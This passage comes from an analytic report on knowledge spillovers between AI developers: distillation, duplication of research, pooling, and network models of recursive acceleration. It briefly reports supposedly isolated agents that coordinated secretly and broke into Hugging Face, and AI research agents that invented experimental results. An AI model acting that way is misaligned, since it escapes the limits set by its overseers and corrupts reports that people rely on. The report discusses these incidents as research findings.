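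| Training on a rival's outputs | similar phrasing, with weaker results on skills the outputs do not show |
| Independent discovery | dated work from before the disclosure, with different details |
| Shared hardware | gains arrive with new chips and disappear at equal training compute |

Muon's formula is an example of an arbitrary detail. Its developers found the numbers 3.4445, 4.7750 and 2.0315 with an improvised gradient-based search, and many others would work, so a company that uses exactly these has almost certainly copied them. *Muon* uses all three, along with a scaling rule from Moonshot's paper, so it drew on both the original idea and Moonshot's improvement to it.

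Other cases are mixed, including one that Anson Ho describes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only its general design. Within seven months a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which it published on the same day DeepMind published the details of AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold scored 80 percent on a standard measure, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90 percent. The academics could not have copied the unpublished details, but they knew the approach worked, and that knowledge alone can save a team months of work on other approaches.

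Comparing published methods with similar secret ones could show how much time disclosure saves rivals. If rivals adopted published methods after 5 months on average but took 14 months to find their own equivalents of secret ones, publication would save them 9 months. The comparison would overstate this saving if companies mostly published methods that rivals were about to discover anyway.

### Training on a rival's outputs

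A company can also learn from a rival's model without knowing how the rival trained it, by sending the model many questions and training its own model on the answers. People usually call this distillation, although the term originally meant training on the rival model's full set of probabilities for each word. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which Ho estimates could have produced 100 billion tokens. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models.

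How much survives depends on the size of the student and the skill. Epoch AI gives these results for R1 and models that learned from it:

| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Mathematics (MATH) | Graduate science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion parameters | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

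These scores overstate how much the students learned from R1, because the students could already answer some of the questions before learning from it. Guessing gives 25 percent on GPQA, so the smallest student got less than a fifth of the way from guessing to R1's score.

Ho thinks distillation could cut compute needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, but probably not ten-fold. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so he doubts distillation alone could close the gap. The developer of the distilled model still has to run its own reinforcement learning, and the leading developer can restrict access to its best models.

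Kimi K3 may show the limits of distillation. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that it rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on important benchmarks. But when AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested it on hacking, it was far behind the leading American models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason. If American developers' models refuse to help with attacks, a model trained on their answers would learn little about hacking. Moonshot may also have spent less effort on hacking skills, so the result doesn't prove that the company trained on another model's outputs.

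### What other fields can show

Nobody can randomly choose which AI companies receive their rivals' ideas. Economists have looked outside AI for events that came close to this kind of random assignment.

Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen (2013) studied American companies in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*. A company can learn from another company's research but also lose customers because of it. To separate the two effects, they measured how much companies overlapped in the technologies they patented and in the markets they sold to. To isolate the effect of research spending, they used changes in federal and state tax credits, which made research cheaper for some companies than others for reasons unrelated to new ideas. The knowledge gains were larger than the lost business. They estimated the return on research at about 55 percent for society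 and 21 percent for the company that paid for it.

Ho cites a related estimate that a company's market value grows by 2 to 3 percent when companies with similar technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. Extending that to a ten-fold rise in spending would give a 1.6- to 2-fold gain in market value. This extrapolation goes far beyond the data, and market value is not the same as efficiency, but the result supports his view that spillovers would not make up for a ten-fold gap in compute.

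*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, by Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger (2018), studies how the First World War and the boycott that followed affected science by cutting scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. Scientists whose fields had depended on leading research from the other side afterwards published fewer papers in top journals, and produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, than scientists who had depended on research at home. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research reduced output twice as much as losing access to the top 3 percent.

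A 1956 antitrust settlement made Bell, the American telephone monopoly, license all its existing patents free of charge. Martin Watzinger and colleagues measured follow-on innovation by comparing later citations of those patents with citations of similar patents from other companies. It rose by about 17 percent in the first five years, mostly because of young and small companies. It did not rise in telecommunications equipment, where Bell still controlled the market and could keep competitors out.

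The concentration of value in a few results probably holds in AI too. If so, the number of papers a company shares is a poor measure of transfer, and one withheld training method could matter more than hundreds of published studies. Bell's case also suggests that free ideas do little for companies that lack something else they need, which in AI is often computing power. The percentages apply much less well to AI. Bell's patents were already public, so the settlement removed a legal barrier, whereas AI companies protect their methods mainly through secrecy. The wartime break also lasted for years, much longer than the lags between AI models.

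### The need for in-house skill

If absorptive capacity comes from doing research, a company that does none should gain less from what it buys. Bruno Cassiman and Reinhilde Veugelers (2006) examined this in *In Search of Complementarity in Innovation Strategy*, using a survey of Belgian manufacturers. They compared companies by the share of sales that came from new or improved products. In-house and bought research reinforce each other if

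both − bought only > in-house only − neither

Suppose the shares are 20 percent for companies that both buy research and do their own, 8 percent for those that only buy it, 12 percent for those that only work in-house and 5 percent for those that do neither. In-house research then adds 12 points when a company also buys research, but only 7 when it doesn't. The Belgian companies fitted this pattern, and it was stronger for those that relied more on universities and research centres for information. Bought research may still be useful on its own, and the pattern may exist because well-run companies were more likely to do both.

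Moonshot, for example, could use the Muon contest code for free, but it needed in-house researchers who could work out why the code failed at larger scales and fix it. Chinese developers have also still had to run experiments despite copying others' work. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu used much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. An open-weight model requires less skill, since a company can run it without understanding how to train it. A company is therefore most likely to need its own researchers when the research it buys is a method rather than a finished product.

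### Does easy copying weaken the incentive to do research?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that companies invest too little in research when others can use the results without paying. The gap between the 55 and 21 percent returns is consistent with this. If rivals could copy a frontier company's work immediately and for free, the company might prefer to wait for someone else to pay for the next experiment.

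Whether a real delay leaves enough profit depends on its length, the development cost, and revenue before and after rivals catch up. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $200 million a month while it is ahead, then $50 million a month for the rest of its first year. A four-month lead brings in $1.2 billion that year, which covers the development cost, but a two-month lead brings in only $900 million. The project breaks even with a lead of just under three months.

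Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at MIT, told Fast Company Middle East that the leaders' advantage was shrinking. But Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so customers keep paying for those models while open models catch up on older tasks. According to Epoch AI, large technology companies' capital spending has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out. This makes a collapse in investment look unlikely so far, although much of that money pays for serving customers, and spending might have grown faster with less copying.

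Companies can also respond to copying by publishing less or keeping their best models closed, as Alibaba has done. Estimates of the benefits of transfer should subtract any research that leaders cancel or hide because of copying. If leaders do half the field's research and cut it by a tenth, while copying makes everyone else's half 20 percent more productive, total output rises by 5 percent. The gain disappears if the leaders cut their research by a fifth.

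## Accounting for duplicated work and the limits of parallel research

Doubling the resources spent on research does not guarantee twice the progress. A factory that doubles its staff, machines and materials can make at least twice as much by repeating what it already does. But when two teams do the same research, the second copy of the result is worth almost nothing, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. More organisations therefore speed up a field only if they do different work and can use one another's results.

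Suppose a field has ten open problems. Each team solves five of them a year, picked at random, without knowing what the other teams are doing.

| Teams | Different problems solved, on average | Gain from the last doubling | λ that would give this gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | | |
| 2 | 7.5 | 50% | 0.58 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 25% | 0.32 |
| 8 | 10.0 | 6% | 0.09 |

Two teams that split the list would solve all ten. So the duplication exponent λ depends on how well teams coordinate and how much useful work there is to divide, and it can fall as a field grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that λ could also fall because a fast-growing workforce of AI researchers could do the easily divided tasks first, leaving the ones that are hard to divide.

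*Academia x Industry* (2026) warns that research groups risk rediscovering the same innovations in parallel, and advises them to work out which tools will appear anyway. But few duplicates are exact. The paper expects groups with the same goal to use somewhat different techniques, at least for now, so combining their solutions may still add something.

### Estimates of the duplication exponent

Nobody has measured λ well for AI. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects older estimates from other fields, which run from 0.10 to 0.56. With these values, doubling research effort would raise the pace by 7 to 47 percent. Most estimates come from American patents, and those based on single companies could be too high for a whole field. A company that doubles its research may win patents that a rival would otherwise have won, which raises its count without adding any inventions.

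*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a λ of 0.75 for the economy as a whole, with β, the exponent for how quickly ideas get harder to find, at 2.4. It assumes that research effort grows by 4 percent a year and technology by 1.25 percent, and the two exponents fit those figures exactly:

0.75 · 4% / 2.4 = 1.25%

But a λ of 0.375 and a β of 1.2 would do the same. Cunningham and colleagues show that when the pace is steady, the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort equals λ / β, so an economist can estimate only the ratio from a smooth historical record. To find λ separately, the economist would need a sudden change in research effort, because the pace responds to the extra effort at once, while ideas get harder to find only as technology advances.

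The estimate closest to AI is much higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* averages Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's results for three subfields and gets a λ of 1.40. Doubling the number of researchers would then raise the pace 2.6-fold, which means that researchers help one another more than they repeat one another's work. That seems unlikely to hold in general. The estimate is based on the number of people who published papers, in a period when computing power also grew quickly, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from chips. It is also imprecise, with 90 percent intervals for the returns to research, λ / β, of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2.

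A 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and others concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, but its estimates are reliable only if λ is well above 0. Erdil and colleagues find nothing in the study's data to support that assumption. The American record alone does not show that a growing number of researchers was an important cause of productivity growth, though they accept that there may be other good reasons to believe it.

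A λ of 0.5 is therefore a convenient middle value rather than a finding. Anyone who uses it should also repeat the calculation with values such as 0.2 and 0.75.

### How much pooling could add

The exponent also limits how much a leading company could gain if every organisation shared its research. Suppose the leader employs a share s of the field's researchers, all researchers are equally good, and nobody has shared anything before. (In the earlier formulas for lead times, s was the private share of ideas.) The leader's pace at first depends on its own effort, s · L. After full pooling it depends on the whole field's effort, L, so the pace rises by a factor of

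L^λ / (s · L)^λ = s^(−λ)

With s at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, the factor is 1.58. This is an original calculation, not a published estimate, and other values change it a great deal:

| Leader's share of researchers | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.38 | 2.24 | 3.34 | 5.00 |
| 40% | 1.20 | 1.58 | 1.99 | 2.50 |
| 60% | 1.11 | 1.29 | 1.47 | 1.67 |

These figures are upper bounds for a given λ, mainly because organisations already share a lot. If the leader can already use a fraction f of what outsiders do, the factor becomes

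(s + f · (1 − s))^(−λ)

With s at 0.4 and λ at 0.5, the gain falls from 58 percent to 20 percent if the leader already uses half of the outside research, and to 7 percent if it uses four fifths. These figures also depend on results reaching everyone at once and on every organisation having the skill and computing power to use them. The real gain could exceed the bound only if pooling raised λ, for instance by letting organisations divide up the open problems.

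Like any other one-off gain, this one fades as long as humans do the research. If effort triples every year and λ and β are both 0.5, full pooling eventually gives the leader 2.5 times the algorithmic efficiency it would otherwise have had, equivalent to ten months of progress. If the leader could already use half of the outside research, full pooling adds about four months of progress.

Smaller organisations gain more from pooling research. A rival with a tenth of the leader's researchers would speed up 3.2-fold from the same pooling, twice as much as the leader. Pooling therefore favours a distributed takeoff even when it does little to advance the best models.

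### Spending the savings

The bound also assumes that nobody does less research after pooling, but companies in the semiconductor industry did. Fourteen American chip companies and the federal government set up a research consortium called SEMATECH in 1987, with a budget of about $200 million a year. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow (1996), in *High-Tech R&D Subsidies*, tested whether its purpose was to commit members to research that benefits the whole industry, which should have raised their total research spending, or to help them avoid repeating one another's work, which should have lowered it. Irwin and Klenow estimated that the consortium led members to cut their research spending by about $300 million a year.

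This is some of the best evidence that rival companies duplicate a lot of research, but much weaker evidence that pooling speeds up progress, because the members seem to have used it to spend less. In the example with a 40 percent leader and a λ of 0.5, cutting everyone's research by one fifth would reduce the gain from 58 to 41 percent, and cutting it by three fifths would eliminate the gain. Frontier companies may be more likely to spend the savings on other experiments, since each is trying to stay ahead, but SEMATECH shows that companies don't always do this.

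### A ceiling on parallel work

The research equation assumes that doubling research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion no matter how large the effort already is. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, thinks this is implausible. He gives the example of trying to make a robot factory produce robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers worked on this, the factory's productivity would not double in ten minutes, because they would have to find, implement and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

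He therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools and methods that let researchers divide work, coordinate it and combine the results. An accurate simulator of the production line would count because engineers could test many changes at the same time. So would Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate the work of many AI agents on one project. The scarcer of the two inputs sets the limit:

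usable research effort = min(research inputs, capacity for parallel work)

Two things limit how much research can be done in parallel. First, some steps in an experiment must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, can shorten each experiment. Second, researchers need to make plans that don't overlap, learn from one another's results and combine their work.

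Trammell thinks research inputs have usually been the scarcer of the two. AI could reverse that. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million AI researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million) if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. It also notes that economists have checked the usual equations only against growth of a few percent a year. Taken literally, those equations imply that infinite labour would produce infinite progress in finite time.

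What happens after full automation then depends on how quickly the capacity for parallel work improves. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

| How fast the capacity improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs grow | Progress accelerates as in the usual model |
| Faster than technology as a whole, but slower than research inputs | Progress still accelerates, but more slowly |
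| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Growth may be faster than before, but it does not keep accelerating |

The usual test for self-sustaining acceleration is whether AI algorithms have improved faster than the research inputs behind them. If they haven't, the feedback loop also fails in Trammell's model. If they have, any of his cases is still possible, so a favourable estimate of λ / β is necessary but not sufficient.

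He does not claim that this limit will delay takeoff. Copies of one AI system can start with the same parameters and context, and share code and experiment logs without years of training, so switching from human to AI researchers might raise the capacity a great deal in one step. Individual systems could also become more intelligent, which would speed up research without adding researchers. How fast the capacity improves is an empirical question that hardly anyone has studied.

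The model implies that the most valuable contribution from outside research could change. While research inputs are scarce, a supplier that adds skilled people speeds up the field. Once capacity is scarce, extra AI researchers add nothing, but a published method for coordinating them could help every developer. A second organisation adds capacity if the limit is how many researchers managers or software can coordinate in one group, because a separate group can work beside the first. It doesn't help if everyone must wait for the same three-month training run.

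### Experiments with AI researchers

*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) tested how sharing papers affects the work of AI researchers. Each "laboratory" was a group of AI agents that read papers, planned and ran experiments, and wrote up the results. Laboratories could upload their papers to a shared server, where others could read them immediately. The laboratories' task was to find better ways of prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the 500 problems in the MATH-500 mathematics test. The model solved 70.2 percent of them without any special technique.

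| Condition | Papers written | Best accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, without access to its earlier papers | 40 | 73.4–73.8% | not given |
| One laboratory, with access | 40 | 78.2% | $92.00 |
| Three laboratories sharing papers | 120 | 79.8% | $279.60 |

The largest difference is between the single laboratories. The one that couldn't read its own earlier work made little progress after about ten papers, even though it could still read human research. This comparison shows the value of building on past results, but it involves no exchange between organisations.

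Comparing one laboratory with three is closer to the question of outsourcing, and the benefit was small. Adding two laboratories tripled the cost and improved the best result by 1.6 percentage points, or eight more problems out of 500. Part of that could be luck, since the best of three laboratories will usually beat a single one even if they share nothing. The three sharing laboratories averaged 78.7 percent, compared with 77.4 percent for three further runs of a single laboratory. Every laboratory chose its best technique by its score on the same 500 problems, which favours whoever tries the most techniques.

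Sharing helped more with speed. The three laboratories reached 76.2 percent after seven papers, while the single laboratory needed 23. If that means seven papers each, they wrote 21 in total, so they did about the same amount of work in less than a third as many rounds. Later, the extra work produced much less improvement. Duplication may be one reason, since Schmidgall and Moor found that laboratories sometimes tested similar ideas before they could see one another's results. The remaining improvements may also have been harder to find, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. It also concerns prompting, not the training methods that frontier companies need most.

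The agents also invented results in some papers, so people had to check the code and output before reporting any accuracy figures. Without such checks, a shared server would spread false results as quickly as true ones.

Newer experiments have used far more computing power. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code tried to improve the optimiser in the contest that produced Muon. They made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips. The best result reached the target accuracy in 2,930 training steps, 2 percent fewer than the human record of 2,990. This shows that agents can improve on a well-studied problem, but it cannot be used to estimate λ because the experiment did not compare isolated and sharing groups.

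Trammell proposes using the same contest to get one. An experimenter would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, then see when additional agents mostly repeat work. Keeping the time short would separate the effect of duplication from that of the problem getting harder. His full paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*, also suggests studying the contest's past records. If the improvements work independently, different teams could have found them at the same time, but if each works only in combination with earlier ones, the teams probably had to find them in sequence.

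Such an experiment would need to keep the groups reliably isolated. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an incident in which OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they coordinated through a makeshift message board and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. If supposedly isolated groups secretly shared results, the experiment would underestimate how useful sharing is.

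### When sharing narrows the search

Besides wasting effort or lowering spending, pooling can lead everyone to adopt the same approach too early. David Lazer and Allan Friedman (2007) simulated this in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*. Each simulated problem-solver copied a neighbour that had a better solution, or tried a small change to its own if no neighbour did. Well-connected networks did better at first because good solutions spread quickly, but sparser networks did better in the long run because their members kept exploring different solutions for longer.

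The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2007) found a similar trade-off in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. His simulated scientists choose between two methods, one of which is better, using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If everyone hears from everyone, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence that would change their minds. Groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method.

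These results come from simulations and depend on the settings. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, 2017) showed that the advantage of fewer connections in models like Zollman's does not hold across a wide range of settings. AI companies also differ from the simulated scientists because a company can gain a lot by proving everyone else wrong. The simulations are better evidence that early agreement can harm research than that AI companies share too much.

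AI researchers may make early agreement more likely. Trammell notes that copies of one model tend to have the same biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied. Until then, companies that build their own models have some protection against sharing a blind spot, and they would partly lose that protection if they all rented the same AI research assistant.

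### Rivalry as insurance

Drug development provides some evidence for the value of variety. Arora, Hasan and Miles studied different companies' attempts to develop drugs and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the variety of biological targets raised the chance that at least one attempt would reach the first phase of clinical trials by 25.9 percentage points. The benefit may be smaller in AI, where experiments are usually cheaper and quicker, so companies lose less money on a failed approach and can try another sooner.

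To see what independent attempts add, suppose four equally good groups can choose from many approaches to a problem. Each approach has a 30 percent chance of working, and one group needs a year to test it. The groups can each test a different approach, or all work on the same one and move to the next if it fails. With λ at 0.5, four groups working on the same approach test it twice as fast as one group would.

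| Chance that at least one approach has worked | Four approaches at once | One at a time, λ = 0.5 | One at a time, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 6 months | 0% | 30% | 51% |
| After 12 months | 76% | 51% | 76% |

Without duplication, working together gives the groups at least as good a chance of success as spreading out, both early on and within the year. With a λ of 0.5, working together gives a better chance of early success but a worse chance of any success within the year. The more the groups would duplicate one another's work, the more they gain from spreading out.

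One organisation could spread its own groups across different approaches, so this is not a complete argument for rivalry. But its managers would have to keep funding approaches they expected to fail. Separate companies can disagree about which approaches will fail, and each can fund the one it believes in.

Rivalry can also produce too many attempts. Kannegieter, who reviewed a model of AI takeoff, argues that technologies that are lucrative or important to national security attract more parallel work because every actor has a strong incentive to win. He concedes that this isn't unique to AI. If he is right, the field may already have plenty of protection against a shared mistake, and another company working on the same kind of model would add less than the research equation predicts with a fixed λ.

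The best choice between parallel projects and a single one may change during development. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) models this choice for the United States Air Force. It builds on the idea that parallel projects may be most efficient in the early, cheaper stages of development, and the case for them is clearest when the technical advance sought is large. In AI, several organisations could test different training methods on small models and compare results before anyone pays for a large training run.

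## Calculating whether linked organisations accelerate together

Gains that pass between organisations may only increase the pace of research, or they may produce self-sustaining acceleration. Burtsev calculates which happens, first for one organisation and then for a network.

### One organisation

Burtsev measures an organisation's research capability by what it costs the organisation to complete a fixed set of research tasks. If that cost falls by 1 percent, the better AI makes later research g percent more productive, where g is the recursive gain. The gain includes only contributions that survive the development process. If a better AI could make research 1.6 percent more productive, but half of its contributions fail testing or never reach the next model, g is 0.8.

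The same improvement also makes further progress harder, because the organisation has used up one of the easier ideas. This lowers research productivity by σ percent (sigma). The pace rises on balance if g is larger than σ, so the threshold depends on the ratio

R = g / σ

Suppose σ is 1 and a company gets 10 percent ahead of the path it would otherwise have followed. If g is 0.8, the better AI makes research about 8 percent more productive, but the added difficulty makes it 10 percent less productive. The company then progresses 2 percent more slowly than it would have, and its lead shrinks. If g is 1.2, it progresses 2 percent faster and its lead grows.

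The feedback arrives late, since the company has to turn the improvement into a finished model and put that model to work. If the delay is τ (tau) and the pace is v, a small lead u changes at the rate

du/dt = v · (g · u(t − τ) − σ · u(t))

The pace v multiplies both terms, so hiring more people makes a lead grow or shrink faster but cannot turn shrinking into growth. The delay does not change the threshold between shrinking and growth either, because a lead at the threshold is constant and so is the same size now as it was one delay earlier.

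But even above the threshold, the delay limits how fast a lead can grow. However fast research is, the growth rate cannot exceed ln(R) / τ. With a six-month delay, a lead takes at least 3.6 years to double if R is 1.1, and at least six months if R is 2. Ord similarly concludes that capability can approach infinity by a fixed date, as it does in the most extreme models, only if the delay shrinks rapidly towards zero. He expects a period of faster-than-exponential growth to end once developers can't shorten the delay any further.

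Burtsev's threshold agrees with the research equation. When AI does all the research, g equals the duplication exponent λ and σ equals β, so R equals λ / β. For example, if λ is 0.5 and β is 0.6, R is 0.83.

### Progress above and below 1

Burtsev simulates a single organisation whose capability is measured from 0, today's level, to 1, the limit of current methods. He puts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many tasks, at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI would arrive in 2050, roughly the date experts gave in recent surveys. He assumes that half the potential feedback gets through the development process today and that this share rises with capability. The simulations differ only in the potential gain, which is what g would be if all the feedback got through.

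| Potential gain | Highest R | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

(The values in the second column follow from his formulas.)

Feedback can matter even when R stays below 1. With a potential gain of 0.5, R never exceeds 0.18, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. R may also exceed 1 only briefly. With a potential gain of 3, it starts at 0.75, rises just above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI, because the remaining ideas get harder to find near the limit. Burtsev notes that a new architecture could raise the limit and start another period with R above 1.

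### The reproduction matrix

For several organisations, Burtsev puts the same ratio into a table, the reproduction matrix K. Each entry is the effect of a gain at one organisation on later research at another, divided by the rising difficulty that the receiver faces. Here it is for two equal companies:

| | Gain at A | Gain at B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Effect on B | 0.3 | 0.8 |

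Alone, either company would lose a fifth of any gain each time it went round the loop. This is what happens to a gain of 1 that starts at A:

| Round | A | B | Total | A without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 1.21 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.33 | 0.51 |

The total grows by 10 percent a round, although each company's internal entry is below 1. A's share starts to recover after the third round because of what comes back from B. In the long run the two companies' gains become equal, and each then grows by 10 percent a round. This long-run factor, 1.1, is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix, or the network reproduction number. (Real gains don't circulate in separate rounds, but the threshold is the same.)

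For two organisations there is a formula. If a and d are their internal entries, and b and c are the flows in the two directions, then

R_net = (a + d) / 2 + √( ((a − d) / 2)² + b · c )

If both internal entries are below 1, the pair passes the threshold when

b · c > (1 − a) · (1 − d)

Two companies at 0.8 need b · c to exceed 0.04, so flows of just over 0.2 each way are enough. A flow in only one direction is never enough, however large, because the product is then zero.

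### What outsourcing changes in the matrix

| Case | Internal entries | Flows between them | R_net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company and supplier, one way | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 to the company, 0 back | 0.8 |
| Company and supplier, both ways | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.4 each way | 1.0 |
| Two equal companies | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.1 each way | 0.9 |
| The same two, after moving work outside | 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.2 each way | 0.9 |

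In the first case, the supplier improves its own methods and sells the results, but nothing it gets from the company improves its research. The supplier adds to the company's pace, much as extra staff would, without changing the threshold. The addition can still be large. If the company receives one unit of outside gain every round and 80 percent of the accumulated gain is kept each time, the total levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.8), or five units. If 90 percent were kept, it would level off at ten.

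In the second case, the supplier also uses the company's AI, for instance to design better training environments, and the pair reaches the threshold. Some suppliers probably have this kind of return flow, such as Mercor, which uses AI models heavily. But a supplier that uses AI only to produce more of the same tasks would add little to b · c, because its research would not improve.

In the last two rows, two companies each move some research to the other. Every company still gets a total of 0.9. The total would fall to 0.85 if half of the moved gain were lost in the transfer, and rise above 0.9 if the other company were better at the work.

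A company is worse off if it hands research to a supplier that doesn't use the company's AI. If the company's internal entry drops from 0.8 to 0.7 and nothing flows back to the supplier, R_net also drops to 0.7. The company may still progress faster for a while if the supplier is cheap or skilled, but it has weakened its own feedback. If the supplier's internal entry is 0.2, restoring R_net to 0.8 would require the flows in each direction to have a product of 0.06, such as 0.3 one way and 0.2 the other.

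### Closed, open and competing networks

Burtsev applies the matrix to three imagined versions of the AI industry, all based on the simulation with a potential gain of 3.

| | Closed laboratories | Open ecosystem | Global competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research effort | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Feedback delay | 0.3 years | 0.5 years | 1 year |
| Internal entries at the start | leader 1.0, others below 1 | all below 1 | all below 1 |
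| Transfer | weak | strong | uneven, mainly between the leading blocs |
| Years until the first AGI | 10.4 | 9.8 | 9.0 |
| Years until the first superintelligence | 16.5 | 12.6 | 13.4 |
| Years between the two | 6.1 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

Global competition, which starts with a network reproduction number of about 1.15, produces AGI first. The open ecosystem produces superintelligence first, despite having the lowest research effort.

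But the scenarios are weak evidence that openness would speed up a real takeoff. Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate different mechanisms and says they are not forecasts. Effort, delay, internal gains and transfers all change from one scenario to the next, so nobody can attribute the difference in dates to openness alone.

A fairer test would keep each company's total gain the same and change only where it comes from. For equal companies, the result can be worked out without a simulation. If each of three companies has an internal entry of 0.5 and gets 0.3 from each of the other two, its total is 1.1, and it follows the same path as a single isolated company with an entry of 1.1 and the same delay. In this model, openness speeds up progress only if it increases the total, and Burtsev assumes the size of that increase.

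The model also leaves out one way in which organisations get in each other's way. Each company's discoveries make research harder for that company, but they don't use up anyone else's opportunities. Rivals working on similar models often look for the same ideas, and a company that copies a method no longer has that method left to discover. In the example of two equal companies, suppose a discovery makes research harder for the other company too, by a share h of the difficulty it creates for its owner. The result becomes

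R_net = 0.8 + 0.3 − h

A share of only 10 percent brings the network from 1.1 down to the threshold.

Another problem is that adding members can push the network past 1 even if they have nothing new to offer. Suppose every company has an internal entry of 0.5. If each pair exchanges 0.1 in both directions, a large enough network passes 1. If each company can instead absorb only 0.3 in total from everyone else, the network's size makes no difference.

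| Number of companies | 0.1 from each other company | 0.3 from all others together |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The second assumption seems more accurate for large networks, because there are limits on parallel work and on how much research a company's staff can absorb. An analyst who adds a company to the matrix should therefore reduce the existing flows, unless the new company does something the others don't. Burtsev's matrix has no negative entries, so without this adjustment adding a company can never lower the result.

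### How far the industry is from the threshold

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the feedback by multiplying three numbers. There is self-sustaining acceleration if

(return to research) · (research gain per index point) · (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

The calculation uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency increases 2.7-fold, which raises its natural logarithm by 1. The return to research, λ / β, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research effort. The calculation assumes that both triple every year, so the return is 1. For the organisations to accelerate together, each extra index point would therefore need to raise research productivity by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching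 from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15 percent more productive.

They estimate the actual gain at about 9 percent per point. In a survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the Claude model of February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers more productive. Spreading the fourfold gain evenly over those 16 points gives ln(4) / 16, or about 0.09 per point. The product of the three numbers is then about 0.56.

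Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, which would put the industry even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each was worth 17 percent, and the industry would already be above the threshold. Two of the paper's co-authors wrote in a note for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that the calibration is "very loose and meant to be a first draft".

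The 0.56 is closer to an estimate of the network reproduction number than of one company's internal gain, because the threefold growth in efficiency describes the whole field and already includes whatever companies learned from one another. Entering 0.56 in the matrix as an internal gain and then adding transfers would count those transfers twice. An analyst would have to divide it to get the entries. For example, with three equal companies, if half of each gain survives at each of the others, the internal entry is 0.28 and each flow is 0.14. Ending all transfers would then cut the feedback in half, from 0.56 to 0.28.

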